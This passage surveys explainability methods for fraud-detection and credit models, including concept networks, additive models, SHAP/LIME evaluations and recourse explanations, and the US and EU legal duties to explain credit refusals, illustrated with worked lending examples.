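The analysts wanted explanations they could check against their team's usual reasoning. Feedzai, a fraud-detection company whose researchers worked on both experiments, had already begun building explanations from analysts' concepts. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan and Saleiro (2020) trained one network to predict both fraud and the concepts behind it. Expert feedback improved the network's predictions of the explanations by about 13.6%, but this figure does not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

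Self-explaining concept networks can miss more fraud than other models. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) compared models set to wrongly flag 5% of legitimate purchases. A self-explaining concept network caught 60.6% of fraud, an ordinary network caught 65.6%, and LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, caught 68.3%.

ConceptDistil therefore leaves the fraud model alone and trains a second network to explain it. Analysts labelled 2,643 purchases with six concepts, such as "suspicious device" and "good customer history". Programs trained on some of those labels then estimated the concepts for hundreds of thousands of other purchases. The second network learns to predict the concepts and imitate the fraud score by minimising

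L = λ × (error in the imitated score) + (1 − λ) × (average error in the concepts)

where λ sets the balance between the two. It computes the imitated score as

ŷ = Σ αᵢĉᵢ

where ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i and αᵢ is its weight. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and change from purchase to purchase. An analyst sees which concepts are probably present and how much each contributed to the imitated score.

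ConceptDistil explains decisions with concepts, as a bottleneck model does, but its explanations are post-hoc because the original model still makes the decision. If an analyst corrects the concept "suspicious device", the correction can change ConceptDistil's imitation of the original model's score, but not the original score.

Bento and colleagues measure fidelity as 1 minus the average gap between the imitated and real scores. Fidelity was 97.1% for the neural network and 91.4% for LightGBM, so the average gaps were about 0.03 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The concepts were less reliable, scoring about 0.77 and 0.76 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

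High fidelity doesn't show that the fraud model used these concepts. If "suspicious device" has a probability of 0.9 and "suspicious email" 0.1, weights of 0.625 and 0.375 give a score of 0.6, while weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.3. The network computes the weights from the whole purchase, so it can match very different fraud scores with the same concept probabilities. The weights are also always positive, so the contribution of "good customer history" can never be negative, even though a good history should count against fraud.

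*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) added links between concepts, so that a poor customer history can raise the probability of a suspicious device. Its fidelity to a neural network was about 99% in the versions that received the real fraud score as an input, where a close match is unsurprising, and between 96 and 97% in the versions that did not.

They also trained a concept bottleneck model to detect fraud directly. It caught 47% of fraud, compared with 63% for the unrestricted network. But the bottleneck model was trained on 460,000 uncertain purchases, while the unrestricted network apparently had all 4.8 million, so the gap may be due as much to the difference in training data as to the use of concepts.

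### Additive models and the FICO challenge

Credit scoring has a longer tradition of readable models. An additive model sums separate terms, one for each feature, so a lender can plot each term as a curve and see how the score changes with, say, the length of an applicant's credit history.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the additive model that won a prize in FICO's 2018 competition. The data covered about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 features each. The task was to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

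Their curves are step functions. For a feature called "external risk estimate", where higher is safer, every applicant with a recorded value starts at −1.094 points. The model adds 0.768 if the value is below 81, 0.595 if below 76, 0.748 if below 71 and 0.782 if below 64. An applicant with a value of 73 meets the first two conditions, for a total of 0.269 points. Because none of the added amounts can be negative, a safer value can never raise the predicted risk.

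The model sorts the features into ten groups, such as "delinquency", and calculates a risk for each:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + sum of the points in group k)

Here bₖ is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability. A second formula of the same kind combines the ten risks into one. The groups resemble the concepts in a bottleneck model, except that a reader can follow every step from the original columns.

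| Model | Accuracy with staircase features | Accuracy with original features |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | – |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Best neural network | 73.1% | 69.9% |

The differences in the first column are too small to matter. Preparing the features well made more difference than choosing a complicated model, perhaps partly because the original data used codes such as −9 for missing values. This result supports the view of Rudin, one of the paper's co-authors, for data of this kind. It doesn't show whether the same would hold with the hundreds of features some lenders use.

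IBM won first place with a still simpler model. It had two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model, according to *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021). FICO asked data scientists to predict each model's output from its explanations, and scored the entries on the data scientists' accuracy and speed. Two short rules have an obvious advantage in that test, which did not measure whether anyone made better loans. A yes-or-no rule is also less useful to a lender that wants to rank applicants or set interest rates.

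Newer comparisons of neural and interpretable credit models are scarce. In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Ye and Chen (2025) applied LIME and SHAP to several kinds of credit model, including neural networks, and argued that lenders can use the more complex models and still explain them. But running SHAP on a network doesn't establish that the resulting explanation is correct.

### Testing explanation tools on lending models

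FinRegLab, an American non-profit, and researchers at Stanford evaluated tools from seven companies alongside open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and a third method (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). The models they used were trained on American credit records and ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers used indirect tests. They checked whether applicants who resembled a refused person on the features a tool had picked were also likely to be refused. They also improved the values of those features and measured whether the predicted risk fell more than when they improved random or closely correlated features.

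Some tools passed both tests even on complex models, while others did no better than random features. The successful tools all used SHAP and picked the features that had raised the predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size regardless of sign, worked on simple models but performed poorly on complex ones. Ignoring the sign is a poor way to explain a refusal, because a feature that helped the applicant, such as a long credit history, could top the list of reasons.

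The successful tools largely agreed with one another. Many of their remaining disagreements on complex models disappeared when the researchers grouped related features, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Disagreement between tools therefore looks less serious in lending than a comparison of single features would suggest, provided the lender has chosen a good tool. The published results omit the companies' names, so lenders can't use them to choose a product.

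FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that no single explanation tool was best for every regulatory task. Even the best tools rarely found a few features whose improvement would reverse a refusal of credit. Changing broader groups of features was a more plausible route to approval. Dropping the few features that the tools identified as sources of racial and other disparities barely improved fairness and made predictions worse. Automated searches for alternative models did better.

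The evaluation did not cover inherently interpretable models, so it can't show whether a lender would do better with one. It also did not test whether loan officers made better decisions with the tools.

### What a concept layer adds to a table

Finance data are mostly tables whose columns already have names, such as "months since the last missed payment". In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) say that with such features an algorithm doesn't need to construct its own representation, and that most methods then perform almost equally well.

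A named feature can still be unclear. The "external risk estimate" in the FICO data, for example, combines several other markers of risk, so an additive model can show exactly how many points the estimate adds but not where it came from.

A concept layer could still help by condensing hundreds of columns into a few ideas, and FinRegLab's results suggest that grouping is useful. But a lender can often do this with simple arithmetic. For example, it can define "high debt for income" using two columns and a threshold, without training a network on people's labels.

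Being able to correct a model's concepts also matters less in lending than in radiology. A concept bottleneck model lets a radiologist correct the encoder's incorrect prediction about a bone spur. If a loan file wrongly lists a missed payment, the loan officer can correct the file and rerun any model, even an opaque one.

Concepts are more useful when applying them requires judgement. No single column in the data records whether a delivery is suspicious, and an analyst may have to compare the addresses, the items and the customer's history. Even these concepts may leave out a lot of information. In the purchases that Feedzai's analysts labelled, "suspicious delivery" was the most common warning sign among the fraudulent ones, but it applied to only 31% of them and to 20% of the legitimate ones.

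Evidence on concept-based neural networks in finance is very limited. The fraud results above come from one company, and ConceptDistil and DiConStruct both used a retailer's data set of about 5.5 million transactions. Neither paper tested whether analysts made better decisions with the concepts. None of the lending studies here tested a neural network that learned its concepts from people's labels.

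## Reasons given to people refused credit

A fraud analyst can overrule a model, and a loan officer can correct the file and run the model again. A person refused a loan can do neither, and often sees only a letter. She may suspect that the lender used wrong information about her, or she may want to know what would get her a loan next time, which a list of attributions isn't designed to show.

### The cheapest way to reverse a refusal

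Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to differ for the decision to change. To find such a counterfactual explanation, software searches for an altered applicant x′ who resembles the real applicant x but whom the model would approve. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's score, t is the score needed, and d measures how far apart the two applicants are. The software raises λ until the altered applicant's score is close enough to t.

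Nothing in this formula stops the software from suggesting that the applicant be ten years younger. *Recourse* is a change that a person could really make to obtain a different decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search for the least costly allowed change, a:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) ≥ t and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes this applicant can make. For example, it might include reducing her debt to no less than zero and exclude any change to her age.

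A hypothetical lender calculates an applicant's score as 0.04 times income minus 0.10 times debt, both in thousands of dollars, and requires a score of 1.0 to pass.

| | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 40 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Typical applicant | 60 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Refused applicant after repaying 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Refused applicant after earning 10 more | 50 | 10 | 1.0 |

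A refused applicant loses 0.8 points for her income and 0.5 for her debt, compared with the typical applicant. Integrated gradients and the Shapley formula both give these figures, so income is the main reason for her low score. Yet she could pass by repaying $4,000 of debt without earning more. If her debt stayed the same, she would have to earn another $10,000 a year to pass.

The attribution is correct, but it accounts for the whole gap of 1.3 points between the refused applicant and a typical applicant, who passes with 0.9 to spare, while she needs only 0.4 more to pass. The ranking of reasons also depends on whom she is compared with. Compared with someone who has an income of 45 and a debt of 4, and who would also pass, she loses 0.6 points for debt and only 0.2 for income.

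Recourse also depends on a choice, because someone has to decide how to score the difficulty of each change. Suppose an applicant could qualify by repaying $4,000 of debt or by earning $10,000 more. If each $1,000 repaid counts as 1 and each extra $1,000 earned counts as 0.5, repaying scores 4 and earning more scores 5, so the software recommends repaying. If the software instead divides each change by how much that feature usually varies among applicants, say $4,000 for debt and $15,000 for income, repaying scores 1 and earning more scores 0.67, so it recommends the raise. Few people can arrange a raise, even though it may be the smaller change statistically. A lender that doesn't know an applicant's circumstances would do better to show her both options.

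Some applicants have no recourse. A pensioner with a fixed income of 20 and a debt of 2 also scores 0.6, but paying off the whole debt would raise the score only to 0.8. With a linear score, an optimisation program can establish that no allowed change is enough. Telling the pensioner this would be kinder than sending a letter that gives "income" as the reason and leaves the impression that the pensioner could do something about it.

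### Whether the advice holds up

The smallest change that would get an applicant approved takes her exactly to the pass mark, leaving no margin. Suppose she spends a year repaying the $4,000, and the lender meanwhile raises the pass mark to 1.1. The lender will refuse her again even though she followed its advice. Retraining the model can have the same effect by shifting the weights, and so can a small fall in her income. The lender could build in a margin by telling her to aim for 1.2, but she would then have to repay $6,000. It could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, so that the lender, which controls the updates, would bear the risk of them. The example shows only that advice can go out of date; how often it does depends on how much lenders change their models between one application and the next.

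Similar people can also receive different advice. An applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 4.4 scores 0.56 and can pass by clearing the debt. Another with an income of 24 and a debt of 4 also scores 0.56, but would reach only 0.96 without any debt and must also earn more. This difference is easy to justify because anyone can check the sum. In a neural network, the effect of each input on the score can vary sharply between similar applicants, so the smallest change that would get them approved may be quite different, and neither they nor the lender could tell by inspection whether the difference made sense.

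Following the advice on one input may change another. Suppose the lender's model also added 0.05 points for each $1,000 of savings, and the applicant still started at 0.6. If she repaid her debt out of savings, each $1,000 would gain her 0.10 points and lose her 0.05, so she would have to repay $8,000 instead of $4,000. A program that changes one input at a time would not account for this.

In FinRegLab's evaluation, which provides the best evidence from realistic credit models, the tools rarely found a few features whose improvement would reverse a refusal. Even that test only changed numbers in a file, which is easier than changing one's finances. A proper test would give some refused applicants recourse advice and others the usual letter, then follow them until they reapplied.

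### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons in writing, or to tell her how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, so it can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

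*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to opaque models. In it, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The circular quotes the official interpretations of Regulation B, which require the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the real reason is missing from the regulation's sample form, a lender using the form can't tick the nearest listed reason instead. It must name the real one even when the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car.

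However, the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". In the example, a letter listing "income" and "amount of debt" could meet the requirement without mentioning $4,000. This is in tension with one of the law's purposes, since a federal appeals court held in 1983 that the notices should educate consumers as well as protect them. The CFPB explained that people who know the reasons can try to improve their credit status or have a mistake corrected. The applicant who sees "income" listed first may spend a year looking for better-paid work when paying down a loan would have been enough.

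Post-hoc methods can satisfy the American rule if they are accurate. The CFPB said in an endnote that such methods approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. That description applies better to LIME, which trains a second, simpler model, than to a Shapley calculation that reruns the lender's own model. But the Shapley formula can still produce an unlawful reason. One way of treating unknown features, described earlier, can give an applicant's postcode an attribution even though the model never used it, and a letter naming the postcode would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored.

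A lender with a concept bottleneck model could write to the applicant and name the concepts that lowered the score, such as "high debt for income". If the score for that concept also carried hidden information about something else, the reason given would be readable but might be wrong about what the model had scored. An additive model is the safest choice here because the lender can read each contribution directly, although the lender still has to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

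A lender that relies on a purchased credit score must also disclose up to four key factors behind the score under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. The CFPB warned that listing these factors does not satisfy the separate duty to give reasons for the refusal. The reasons can easily differ from the factors, since the lender may have refused the applicant over something that was not used to calculate the score.

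### Whether the American guidance still stands

On 12 May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew the 2022 circular and a 2023 circular on the proper use of the sample forms. Both were among dozens of documents listed in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The bureau argued that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, but it did not argue that these two circulars had misread the law.

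Lenders still have to give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, and the circulars were never binding. But the federal bureau is now less likely to act. The CFPB said it would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require and would not prioritize pursuing companies that depart from withdrawn guidance. It pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and the states have overlapping powers. Private lawyers may also bring cases, and the National Consumer Law Center, an American non-profit, has published advice on how they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. NCLC (2025) counts 67 withdrawn documents in all.

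The regulation is also changing. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October 2026 because the bureau had removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B. Whatever the outcome, the requirement to state specific reasons is in the Act itself, which only Congress can amend. The more detailed rules, such as the one against ticking the nearest box, are less secure because the bureau can amend them.

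Colorado is going further than federal law in one respect. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct errors. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The right to see and correct the data would help someone whose file wrongly shows a missed payment, even if the model is opaque, but it would do little for the applicant in the example, whose data were right.

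### A European case about a ten-euro contract

The leading ruling in the European Union arose when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, the company replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and reported a score that suggested her credit was very good.

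The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK an explanation. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but lost in court in October 2019. When CK tried to have that judgment enforced, the city of Vienna decided that the company had already told her enough, although it had added nothing since the judgment. A second Austrian court then referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after CK had first won. The case is not an encouraging example of enforcement, because few people would persist for so long over a phone contract.

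The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The CJEU held that this amounts to a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and why it produced that result. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and how, well enough to challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU wanted less mathematics and more explanation than an expert appointed by the Austrian court, who had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and other people's scores over a twelve-month period so that she could check the result.

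The ruling's one concrete suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the applicant in the example, "with $4,000 less debt you would have passed" would be a good start, but she couldn't tell from that alone that the lender had also used her income. The lender should therefore give the corresponding figure for each item of data.

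A right to an explanation is not a right to recourse. The expert's list of the personal data behind CK's score included her date of birth, address and sex. Telling her that she would have passed if she were older might explain the decision and help her challenge it as discriminatory, but she couldn't change her age the way a borrower can reduce a debt.

The CJEU required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which in practice means the explanation must be faithful to the model. It did not rule on post-hoc methods as such. A counterfactual meets this requirement fairly easily, since the company can rerun the real model with the changed data and confirm that the result flips. A list of LIME weights is riskier because it describes a simplified copy of the model, and the company would have to show that the copy was accurate for the person refused credit.

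The ruling also allows a company's explanation to be checked. If a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A check was plainly needed in CK's case, because the Austrian court saw clear signs that the company's account contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract.

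The duty can fall on the company that calculates a score even when another company makes the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into or end a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. This right may not apply if a loan officer gives the score only modest weight. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the EU changed its AI rules in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

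### Article 86 and its start date

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which can cover decisions in which a human had more influence. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the "deployer", the organisation that used the system, such as a bank. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a European leasing trade body, notes that Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud.

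The bank has to explain the role the AI system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A post-hoc method such as SHAP could supply part of this by showing, for example, that debt and income contributed most to the score, but it can't show how a loan officer then used the score. If the officer refused the loan because of a doubtful payslip, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would leave out the main element of the decision.

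On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Austrian social affairs ministry gave that date for the article in a consumer manual (Sozialministerium (2025)). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed much of the Act, including the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the obligations on their providers and deployers. For Annex III systems, these rules and obligations now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, as the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms.

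The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act probably gives a refused borrower little before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. If a high-risk system is already in use when those rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. This limit covers every credit model that a private bank uses today. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. A court could read these provisions more generously, but a borrower refused in December 2026 would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

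Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it doesn't apply where the GDPR entitles someone to an explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, acknowledges this in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), but argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should still carry over because both laws use the word and serve a similar purpose. That seems right. BEUC also argues that an explanation should let people recognise breaches such as biased data or poor human oversight, but it is less clear that Article 86 supports this. A bank can describe the main elements of one decision without disclosing how the model was tested, and an attribution or counterfactual for a single applicant wouldn't reveal that either.

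BEUC wants official guidelines to settle these points and to require a prompt, reasoned reply from any company that thinks it owes no explanation. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. Under Article 86 the borrower has to ask for an explanation, whereas an American lender must at least tell her how to get its reasons.
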